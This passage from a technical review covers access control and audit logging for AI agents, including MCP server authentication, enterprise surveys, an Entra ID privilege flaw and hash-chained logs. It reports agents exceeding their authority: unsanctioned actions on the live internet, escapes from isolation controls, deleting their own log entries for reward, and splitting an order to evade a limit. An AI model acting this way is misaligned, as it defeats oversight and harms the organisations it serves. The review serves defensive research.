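Lee and colleagues attribute the better result in the second row to separating the two jobs. But Claude Opus 4.8 was also the only model that never made an unnecessary lookup itself, so it may just be better at this judgement. Klisura and colleagues found that a stronger checker helped much more than a separate step did, which supports the second explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare approvers of equal skill, some running on the same model as the proposer. The fixed rule made no errors because it used the researchers' labels for the tasks. It would work equally well in practice only if the hospital already knew what type of task each request was.

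All 12 of DeepSeek's wrong approvals came from the version of the request in which the user tried to override the policy. This suggests that an approver should see the proposed action and the policy but not the proposer's arguments. The checkers in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* received the query and the permissions without the user's question. Neither study tested whether hiding the arguments made a difference.

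Jing's system avoids the problem by having a program decide and sending doubtful cases to a person. Jing did not test groups of agents that work together to get around the rules. However, the results count every request for approval as granted, so an approver that said yes to everything could not have raised the 7.7%. The figure does not cover the possibility that two agents could combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone.

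SEAgent's graph could reveal some approvals of this kind because it tracks requests between agents. Suppose a supplier's email leads one agent to draft an order and another to approve it. The rule about unchecked sources would block the approval, but it would also block every legitimate order that began with a supplier's email. If the drafting agent made a mistake with no outside text involved, both agents would count as trusted and no rule would apply. The company could add a rule that sends all such approvals to a person, but then using an agent to approve orders would save no time.

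## Measurements, surveys and case reports from deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers chose both the permissions and the tasks. Organisations that deploy agents mostly rely on the identities and roles in their existing software, and few publish how they assign them. Evidence about these systems comes from suppliers' guidance, scans of the public internet, surveys and incident reports.

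### Identities and roles in Microsoft's Entra ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's system for managing which people and programs can log in to an organisation's software. Each organisation has its own directory, or tenant. An application logs in through a service principal, the object that holds the application's roles and permissions in that tenant. Microsoft has added Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities. It was still in preview in spring 2026, according to *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, an article by the identity security vendor Silverfort. Entra Agent ID has four kinds of object.

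| Object | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | A template for creating agent identities |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's local copy in one tenant |
| Agent identity | A special service principal with which an agent logs in to services |
| Agent user | An optional, user-like account for an agent that needs an email address or user name |

An agent can have two identifiers, an agent identity and an agent user, and a separation-of-duty rule has to treat them as one party.

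Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on least privilege for agents recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named human owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. It also recommends matching roles to small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than to teams or departments. An agent that both investigates and fixes problems should have separate roles or tools for reading and for making changes. Deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges should require an extra approval.

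Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity the same across tasks and limiting how long its privileges last. Suppose an agent checks a company's overnight backups. Its permanent role only lets it read the backup reports. When it finds a failed backup, the system gives it a second role that can restart that one job, then removes the role when the job finishes. The agent therefore does not choose its own active roles. This depends on the system actually removing the second role because, as Microsoft points out, temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent.

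The guidance also describes how roles grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up and the agent only needs to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants a broader role than necessary and never revisits it. In another common case, an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take a series of actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft recommends software that analyses an agent's total permissions across systems, because reviewing one role at a time would miss these combinations.

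These descriptions of typical mistakes come from Microsoft, which sells the identity system. Microsoft doesn't count how often the mistakes happen or measure whether organisations that follow its advice have fewer incidents.

### Tool servers that do not ask who is calling

A service must identify the caller before it can apply a role. Many agents reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so researchers can check from outside whether those servers ask callers to identify themselves.

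Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for technical signs of MCP in FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that normally opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one mistake, so the count is fairly reliable.

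| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who could connect to a server in the first row could use its tools. Zhou and colleagues found that most of a random sample of these servers were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one held over 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake.

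The 40.55% figure therefore covers publicly indexed servers, many of which may not matter much, but not servers on private networks or behind firewalls, where most companies would keep their important tools. Authentication on those servers could be better because the companies take more care, or worse because they rely on the network to keep strangers out.

The protocol's short history may explain part of the result. The first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 required authentication over the web to use OAuth, and two more revisions that year tightened the rules. Developers who built a server early may never have updated it.

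### The 119 servers with a flaw

Zhou and colleagues also tested servers that did use OAuth, and every one of the 119 they tested had at least one authentication flaw. These servers were not a random sample of the 2,428. The researchers first narrowed the list to 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, which lets an unfamiliar program sign itself up as a client. Registering by hand with every other server would have taken too long. They then removed 999 more:

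| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicates of other servers | 387 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 |
| Connection failures, or registration that did not work | 257 |
| No authentication in practice, or an incomplete login process | 39 |

The most important omission is the 316 servers with strict access controls, which may well be better protected than the rest. If none of them had a flaw, 119 of the 435 servers across the two groups, or 27%, would have one. The true share is probably much higher, but the study doesn't measure it.

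The choice of servers also affects which flaws appear most often. Flaws in automatic registration affected 115 of the 119 servers (96.6%), but every server in the test offered automatic registration. The figure does not cover the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise it.

Having at least one flaw is also common among ordinary OAuth providers. OAuch, an earlier study cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that 97 of 100 left at least one known threat unaddressed, so agent tools may have inherited a common problem. Some evidence suggests that they are worse in one respect. An important protection against stolen login codes could be weakened or left out on 68% of the MCP servers, while OAuch weakened it at 43% of the providers that supported it. The two studies used different tests and samples, so the comparison is only rough.

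The researchers confirmed all 325 flaws by hand but stopped before taking over any real account. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The study is good evidence that attackers had opportunities to attack, but it does not measure how often anyone used them.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), another assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, counting both servers with fixed tokens and those with no authentication. A server without OAuth may still check a token, but *Exposed by Design* found that some tokens were empty or easy to guess. Its wider pool of 640 servers also had 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without a login. A narrow role elsewhere in the system offers little protection on such a server,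 because a caller can bypass the agent and use the tool directly.

### What 177,436 tools allow agents to do

Once authentication has determined who can use a tool, the damage a mistake could do depends on the tool itself. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers. Most came from GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and the rest came from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A language model removed entries that were not servers, then sorted the tools by what they do.

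Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein also obtained download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users download servers with action tools much more often. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In 2024, an overly broad role would mostly have let an agent read too much, but by 2026 it was more likely to let the agent change things as well.

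Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. They made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. These tools are hard to restrict with RBAC because a role can only permit or forbid use of the browser, and an agent with a browser can do whatever the websites allow, including on any account that is logged in. Any finer limits have to come from the websites or from an enforcement point that can identify what each action does.

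Downloads only approximate use, because they show that someone installed a server but not which of its tools an agent called or how often. Stein warns that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, so the figures are much less informative about agents in hospitals or purchasing departments. The model's sorting into the three types was also imperfect, and human experts agreed with its choice 81% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the percentages in the table but are unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 65%.

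Even the server count depends on the method. Zhou and colleagues counted 7,973 that responded over the public internet, and Stein counted 19,388 whose published descriptions listed tools. Wei and Xiong cite a registry census with 22,408 entries in August 2026. Many published servers run only on their users' own computers, so an internet scan would not find them.

### The October 2026 survey

Scans can't show what permissions companies give their agents or who checks the agents' work. Most published figures on these questions come from surveys, many of which security companies fund.

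In October 2026, Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents said their organisations now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that a person had to approve a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The 70% includes organisations that have relaxed only some of their approval rules, so it is not the share that let agents act without any human approval. A company that now lets an agent reset passwords, but still requires a person to approve every payment, would count towards it. The figure does not show which rules companies have relaxed or how far.

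The 49% also depends heavily on the wording. When the survey asked more generally about visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% said they had it, so at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. Incomplete auditing may be reasonable for an agent that only reads public documents, but it would be a serious gap for one that changes access rights.

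Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 26% of survey respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power is in effect an administrator. The survey did not check whether the respondents' companies had set this up.

Illumio has a commercial interest in the results. It sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones and limits the traffic between them. *Illumio named Forrester leader & customer favourite* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its high ranking among suppliers of that technology. Illumio's spokesman concluded from the survey that agents have too much access and too few limits, a finding that helps to sell such a product. This does not make the answers false, and Illumio also published a less favourable result, that only 27% of respondents thought advanced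 AI had made segmentation more important.

The most useful finding for RBAC may be that 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Illumio's spokesman, Raghu Nandakumara, offered a plausible reason. It is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to interrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies plan to tighten the limits later but rarely do. Microsoft describes the same habit in its account of how roles grow.

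### How far the surveys disagree

A random sample of 1,100 people would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the differences between surveys are many times larger. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by Palo Alto Networks, and its figure implies that up to 60% can retrace what their agents did. According to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*, a Salt Security survey found that 12.5% fully track their agents' actions. Illumio's figure of 49% lies between the two. All three figures could be accurate, because "struggle to retrace" and "fully track" are different standards.

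The surveys differ even more on how often agents misbehave. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA, and *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the security company Trellix's survey of 600 chief information security officers.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |
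| Salt Security | Known or suspected unauthorised operations by agents | 49.8% |
| EMA | Agents acted beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Illumio | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| Trellix | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% |

Broader descriptions produce higher figures. Illumio's 76% includes companies where AI recommended something risky, even if nobody acted on it. Its 24% covers only actions that AI produced or triggered. Someone could therefore quote the first row to argue that agents are mostly well behaved, or the last to sell a product that controls them.

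Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, compares two rounds of a VentureBeat survey. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Companies may have become more cautious, but few would rewrite their release rules in a month. A change in who answered could also explain the drop.

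Only one of these surveys asked directly about least privilege. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports EMA and Cequence Security's finding that 33% of organisations give agents only the access they need. The 202 respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Such companies usually have specialist security staff, so the share among smaller companies could be lower. Respondents may also define least privilege loosely, so a company might answer yes even if its roles gave agents as much unneeded authority as the departmental roles in Noyan's experiment.

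### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

A company can assign roles carefully and still grant too much access if the software enforces a role incorrectly. Silverfort found such a case in Entra ID in February 2026. The Agent ID Administrator role lets a person manage AI agents' identities, including who owns them. According to Microsoft's documentation, the role covered only objects that belong to agents.

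In practice, someone with the role could also take ownership of service principals that belonged to unrelated applications. The owner of a service principal can log in as its application and use all its permissions, so if the application had administrator rights over the whole tenant, the person gained those rights too.

Silverfort's explanation is that agent identities are a kind of service principal. The role allowed changes to the owners of agent identities, and the system apparently did not check whether a service principal belonged to an agent. The role could not take over application objects, which are a separate type, and this supports the explanation.

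The role's list of permissions was suitably narrow, but the software granted more than the list contained. A formal analysis of which roles a user can reach would not have found the flaw, because it takes each role's permissions as given. Administrators would not have learned of the flaw from the documentation either. The documentation described the role as privileged, but the Entra interface did not mark it that way, so administrators may have assigned it with less care.

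| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort identifies the flaw |
| 1 March | Silverfort reports it to Microsoft |
| 3 March | Microsoft opens a case |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 4 April | The fix reaches a pre-release stage |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix is in place everywhere |

Microsoft fixed the flaw 39 days after Silverfort reported it. Entra ID now blocks anyone with the role from changing the owner of a service principal that does not belong to an agent. The Hacker News gives the same dates for the report and the fix, but its account relies on Silverfort's findings. Microsoft's change to the software and the reward it paid Silverfort are stronger confirmation.

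Silverfort also looked at its customers' tenants. About 99% had at least one highly privileged service principal worth taking over. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. But few had assigned the Agent ID Administrator role, which an attacker's account needed to exploit the flaw. Silverfort demonstrated the takeover with a test user and describes no real attack.

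These percentages come from an unstated number of Silverfort's identity security customers, which are probably larger and have more complicated systems than the average Entra customer. The 99% figure is still credible for organisations of that kind, because automation and security tools commonly need high privileges. The share that uses agent identities is more likely to differ among other organisations.

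The mistake was in a new administrative role, created when agents were added to an identity system. A human administrator could misuse this role without any AI agent doing anything wrong. Silverfort advises organisations to watch for changes in the ownership of service principals, though such changes can look like routine administration unless somebody compares the role used to make the change with the type of object changed.

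### Agents that misuse permissions they hold

An agent can do harm even if the software has no flaw. Stein cites cases in which production agents deleted live databases by mistake, and others in which they exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes these incidents to the agents' tools, which allowed irreversible actions such as changing databases and sending email. An agent with only tools for reading and analysis could not have deleted a database, however badly it reasoned.

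That points to narrower roles, but they would not prevent every such incident. An agent that only writes reports should not have permission to delete anything, since it can do its job without it. An agent that clears out old records needs permission to delete, which also lets it delete the wrong ones. In the second case, it would help to follow Microsoft's advice and require a separate approval for deletions, or to use a contract that limits how many records one task may remove. Readers usually can't tell from a short description of an incident which case it was.

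In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in 10 of 122 test runs of a cybersecurity challenge had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

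Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure because the agents used access they already had to go far beyond their task. Bhushan contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control to gain more access. Bhushan's example of a containment failure is OpenAI's account of research evaluations in which its models got around isolation controls and reached other organisations' systems.

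The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A stronger sandbox would help against the second, but would not have stopped AISI's agents unless it also blocked part of the internet. The line between the two can be hard to draw. If an administrator forgets to block a network route and the agent uses it, the agent has broken no control, but nobody meant to grant it that access. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, proposes that each service check which person delegated the action and for what task. That would catch more authority failures than a role check, but only if someone had stated the task precisely enough to compare the action with it.

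### Why these figures do not give a rate

A company deciding how much to spend on tighter roles would want to know what share of an agent's actions exceed its authority, but none of these surveys or case reports gives that figure. The surveys count organisations that had at least one incident, so a company with one incident among two agents counts the same as a company with one incident among ten thousand.

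A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every company's agents take n actions a year, and each action independently has probability p of being unauthorised. The share of companies with at least one unauthorised action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Illumio's survey, 24% of respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. Very different values of p fit that result.

| Actions per company per year | Rate that would give 24% |
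|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 3,600 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 million | About 1 in 36 million |

Most companies would worry about the first rate, while the last might be better than that of their human staff. Companies also differ in size and in how they use agents, which makes the rate even harder to estimate from the survey.

The calculation also assumes that companies notice every unauthorised action. About half of Illumio's respondents could not audit everything their agents did, so some of those who reported no problem may have missed one. If such a company improved its logs, it might report more incidents the following year even if its agents behaved the same. For the same reason, companies that monitor their agents carefully could appear to have more incidents than companies that do not.

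Case reports can't give a failure rate because they don't include the total number of runs, and they over-represent dramatic failures that somebody chose to publish. AISI's test does give a rate, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), but all the runs used the same challenge under unusual conditions, and Mythos 5 alone took 17 of the 19 actions. The rate does not apply to a purchasing agent with its safeguards on.

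It is also unclear how much harm narrower roles prevent in practice. EMA and Cequence could compare incidents at the third of organisations that use least privilege with those at the rest, but the first group probably also has better monitoring and different kinds of agents. A fairer test would take similar teams within one company, randomly choose some to receive task-level permissions, and count both unauthorised actions and blocked work.

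A company could estimate its own rate of unauthorised actions without an experiment. Reviewers would take a random sample of its agents' actions and compare each with the user's original request to judge whether it was within what the user had asked for. As with Jarmak's software releases, they would have to check about 3,000 actions and find none unauthorised before the company could be confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

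## Audit logs of agent actions

Reviewers who sample an agent's actions have to work from its audit log, which records who did what, under whose authority, and what the policy decision was. They can't sample an action that wasn't logged, or judge whether an action was within the user's request if the log omits the request.

### What an auditor has to reconstruct

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log may contain enough to answer only some of these. For example, it may record that an agent queried a customer database but leave out the query and the result.

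An auditor who checks a log against a rule may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log is not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the log is never enough if it lacks a field for something the rule depends on, however many events it contains. For example, an auditor can't tell from a log without prices whether an agent kept to a spending limit.

Suppose Ana asks her purchasing agent to order toner. The agent acts on her behalf with both of her purchasing roles active, so it may approve orders, but its contract for this task limits each order to €500. A supplier's email quotes €620. The agent tries to approve an order at that price, and the enforcement point refuses. The record might look like this:

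| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Number 1, 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3, with the versions of its model and tools |
| User | Ana |
| Request | "Order toner for the second-floor printers" |
| Authority | Purchasing clerk and purchasing manager roles; grant 88; contract 17, version 2 |
| Delegation | From Ana to purchasing agent 3, with no sub-agents |
| Inputs | Supplier's email quoting €620 |
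| Proposed action | Approve order 412 for €620 |
| Policy decision | Denied: the roles allow approval, but the price exceeds the contract's €500 limit |
| Human approval | Not requested |
| What ran | Nothing |
| Effect | None; order 412 is still a draft |

Most of these entries correspond to the eight fields defined in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026): the proposed action, the policy decision, human approval, what ran, its effects, the inputs, the software versions and the delegation. The sample also includes Ana's request because Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the instruction that connects an action to a purpose a person approved.

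An audit log needs separate fields for the proposed action and the action that ran. In an early version of Jing's system, an action's content could change after approval, and a log with one field for both would have hidden the change.

The contract's version number lets an auditor check the decision later. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes signed receipts that tie each action to the exact delegation, policy and contract behind the decision. An independent auditor can then apply the same rules to the same action and see whether they get the same result. This suits fixed rules such as a price limit, but it would be less useful if a language model made the decision, since a model can answer the same question differently.

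Denials matter as much as completed actions. If the agent next approves two orders of €310 each from the same supplier, both are within the contract and would look ordinary to a reviewer who saw only them. But the denial a minute earlier suggests that the agent split one order to get around the limit. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which a policy blocks an agent's email and the agent then tries a modified version. They found that current tools rarely record retries and approvals as distinct steps.

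### How a hash chain protects the log

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually change its existing records too. A hash chain makes such changes visible by using a hash function, which turns any record into a short string called a digest. The same record always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that share one.

Each record contains the digest of the record before it. The table shows the three toner records with invented digests, which are much shorter than real ones.

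| Record | Event | Previous digest it carries | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €620 order denied | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | €310 order approved | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | €310 order approved | b27c | 5e10 |

Suppose somebody rewrites record 1 as a routine price check to hide the split order. Its digest changes, say to 91d4, but record 2 still carries the old digest, 3f9a, so a checking program finds the mismatch. If they delete record 2 instead, record 3 carries a digest that matches none of the remaining records.

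The chain doesn't reveal deletions from its end. If somebody deletes record 3, the other two still match. Somebody who controls the whole file can also rewrite record 1 and recalculate every later digest, leaving no mismatches. Digital signatures prevent this only if the forger lacks the signing key, and a company that runs an agent may well hold the key itself. Leaving a copy of the latest digest with somebody outside the company is safer. If an outsider holds 5e10, neither the shortened log nor the rebuilt one will match it.

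A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when it was written. If a faulty tool reports that a payment failed when it went through, the chain preserves the error. The chain doesn't reveal events the system never recorded either, because each new record carries the digest of the last one in the log.

### Agent Flight Recorder and its costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder anchors digests, which means it publishes them on a public blockchain, where the company that runs the agent can't change them.

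The recorder works in batches, for example of 100 events. It pairs up the digests in a batch and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single digest M remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. It lets an auditor confirm that an event belongs to a batch of 100 using only seven other digests, without seeing any other event. The recorder then links batch t to the batch before it:

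Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Only the 32-byte Rₜ and a link to the previous batch go on the blockchain, so the published data reveals nothing about orders or suppliers.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected the changes at every position except the final event, while the batch digests detected them at all ten. They also created rival versions of the log, each with its own intact chain, and only the anchored digests exposed these versions.

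An attacker can still rewrite events that the recorder has not yet anchored. Smaller batches shorten this exposed period but cost more. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event a second, on Ethereum itself and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per batch | Exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
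| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, but the dollar figures also depend on the fees and currency price they assumed.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, though the paper's abstract presents the totals as the additions. Signing the blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took about 26 milliseconds, but a deployed system could do this in the background.

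Separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so this is weak evidence about real investigations.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and a timestamping service may suit two companies that both trust it. Anchoring to a public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on an intermediary beforehand.

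Using a blockchain to approve each action is much slower. Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, tested this in simulated healthcare, stock-control and traffic systems, and it added about 0.4 seconds to each decision. It blocked 14 unsafe actions, but the comparison system had no checks, so an ordinary enforcement point might have blocked them too.

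### Records that never reach the log

Agent Flight Recorder is not designed to guarantee that every event reaches it. Jing measured how many records a log can lose to an ordinary programming fault. The log was complete when the benchmark ran one case at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight.

Jing fixed this by adding a lock that made the processes take turns and by forcing a write to disk after each record. The loss fell to zero in all five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These measurements come from one Windows machine, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. Agent Flight Recorder avoids the problem by sending all events through a single writer.

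The faulty log also contained 12 half-written lines. The program that read the log skipped damaged lines without a warning, so an auditor would not have known that records were missing. An organisation that used the log to decide which agents to promote could overlook some of their failures.

Logs also lose records when part of the logging system stops. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed agents' sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward log records. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run (about 23 of 330) were missing from every log. Without the shutdowns, none were missing.

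Theodoro then estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between incomplete records, as biologists do when they count animals. Suppose the logs contain 80 actions, and the final state of the files and databases shows evidence of 60, of which 48 are also in the logs. The logs therefore contain 80% of those 60 actions. If they contain the same share of all actions, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two sources together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 actions, so about 8 are missing from both.

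In the main test, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300 (90%). The method can fail without warning if the logs tend to lose the same actions that leave no trace in the final state. In a simulation that made such losses a fifth more frequent, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. An agent that read files secretly could cause this error, because reading a file doesn't change it.

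Logs can also lack necessary detail. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool for running scripts, 86% of its actions went through that tool, and the logs recorded each script as a single call. Theodoro also cites a study in which agents deleted their own log entries, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. So no role that an agent can obtain should include permission to change its log.

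### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that works with a company's documents, had a logging fault of this kind. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Copilot could summarise a file without logging that it had opened it, depending on how the user worded the request. Zack Korman found the fault by accident in July 2025 while testing a Pistachio product that relied on the log.

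Korman reported it to Microsoft, which classified it as important. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025. Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, the company had known about the problem for months, and Pistachio adds that a researcher at another security company had disclosed it a year earlier.

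A company investigating a leak during that time could have wrongly cleared the person who read the file. A hash chain detects changes to existing records, so it would not have helped when no record was written. Microsoft's fix confirms that the fault existed, but nobody has published how many logs it affected. Pistachio, which sells security products, told companies with Copilot that their logs were "probably wrong", reasoning that Korman had triggered the fault by accident.

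### Whether the person or the agent acted

When Copilot's logging works, the log uses one type of entry when Copilot opens a file on a user's behalf and another when the user opens it directly, so an investigator can tell the two apart. To find everyone who has read a file, the investigator must search for both types.

If an agent logs in with a user's credentials, the service records only that user. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for actions that carry valid credentials but nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such an action more dangerous than one without credentials because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

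If Ana signs the grant and each agent signs what it delegates to the next, an auditor can verify which keys passed on the authority. But the signatures don't prove that Ana wanted two orders of €310, because she asked only for toner and the model chose the rest. If the agent can use Ana's key, her signature doesn't even show that she was involved. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve this. They suggest asking the person to approve consequential actions, or proving formally that an action is within the original instruction.

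Investigators can sometimes work out which agent did what even when the agents' names are missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's text as it writes. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. On a separate measure, with every agent's name removed, its success rate was only 22–24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. An organisation could use this method as a last resort, but it doesn't show whether an agent followed the policy.

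### Chains that cross organisations

Attribution is harder when one company's agent passes work to another company's agent. Suppose Ana's agent asks a supplier's agent to arrange delivery, and the supplier's agent books an expensive courier that Ana did not want. Her company has a record of the request, and the supplier has a record of the booking. The two logs may use different formats and clocks, and one company may have deleted its records before the dispute begins. Each company also has a reason to favour its own version of events.

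With Agent Flight Recorder, the supplier's record would include the digest of the office's request and the limits of the authority that came with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a signed delegation token, so that the supplier can't claim authority the office never gave. If both companies anchored their logs at the time, an arbitrator can check that neither has changed its records since.

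The arbitrator still needs the records themselves, because the blockchain holds only digests. If the supplier loses its records and nobody else has a copy, the anchored digest proves that a log existed but not what was in it. The companies therefore have to agree beforehand how long to keep the records and when to disclose them.

### The privacy cost of full logs

A log detailed enough to settle such a dispute contains users' requests and any personal data the agent retrieved, so it is a valuable target for thieves. But if an organisation removes recipients' addresses to protect privacy, an auditor can no longer check a rule about who may receive a message. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, allowing access only for particular purposes and limiting how long the organisation keeps the records.

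Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't open the others. This works only if the company cooperates and the auditor receives no other keys. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, that key opens every event in it.

A request to delete personal data is also hard to satisfy, since removing a record would break the chain. A company can instead make the data unreadable by destroying the event's key. It must also destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy data protection law.

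### Whether logging can replace prevention

Logging interferes with work less than blocking does. Jing's full system wrongly denied six of 54 normal tasks, so a company might prefer to let its agents act freely and review the log afterwards. This is reasonable when a reviewer can undo any mistake before it spreads, such as when an agent puts documents in the wrong folders.

Reviewing logs after the fact is a poor safeguard against actions that are fast or irreversible. An agent that takes one action a second takes 86,400 in a day, so a daily review might find a mistake only after the agent had repeated it thousands of times. Review also can't undo an irreversible action, such as sending a customer list to a stranger.

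A log also deters human staff, because they know they may have to explain what they did, but it doesn't deter an agent following an injected instruction. An attacker who takes over the computer running the agent can write false entries from then on, and anchoring will preserve them just as it preserves true ones.

Audit logs also need to cover blocked actions. Surapani and colleagues point out that an organisation can't tell correct refusals from mistaken ones if its system doesn't record the reason for each.

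Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that both checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. A company that already logs every action would therefore save little time by leaving out the check. The larger drawbacks of prevention are the legitimate work it blocks and the effort of writing the rules.

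### Legal duties and official guidance

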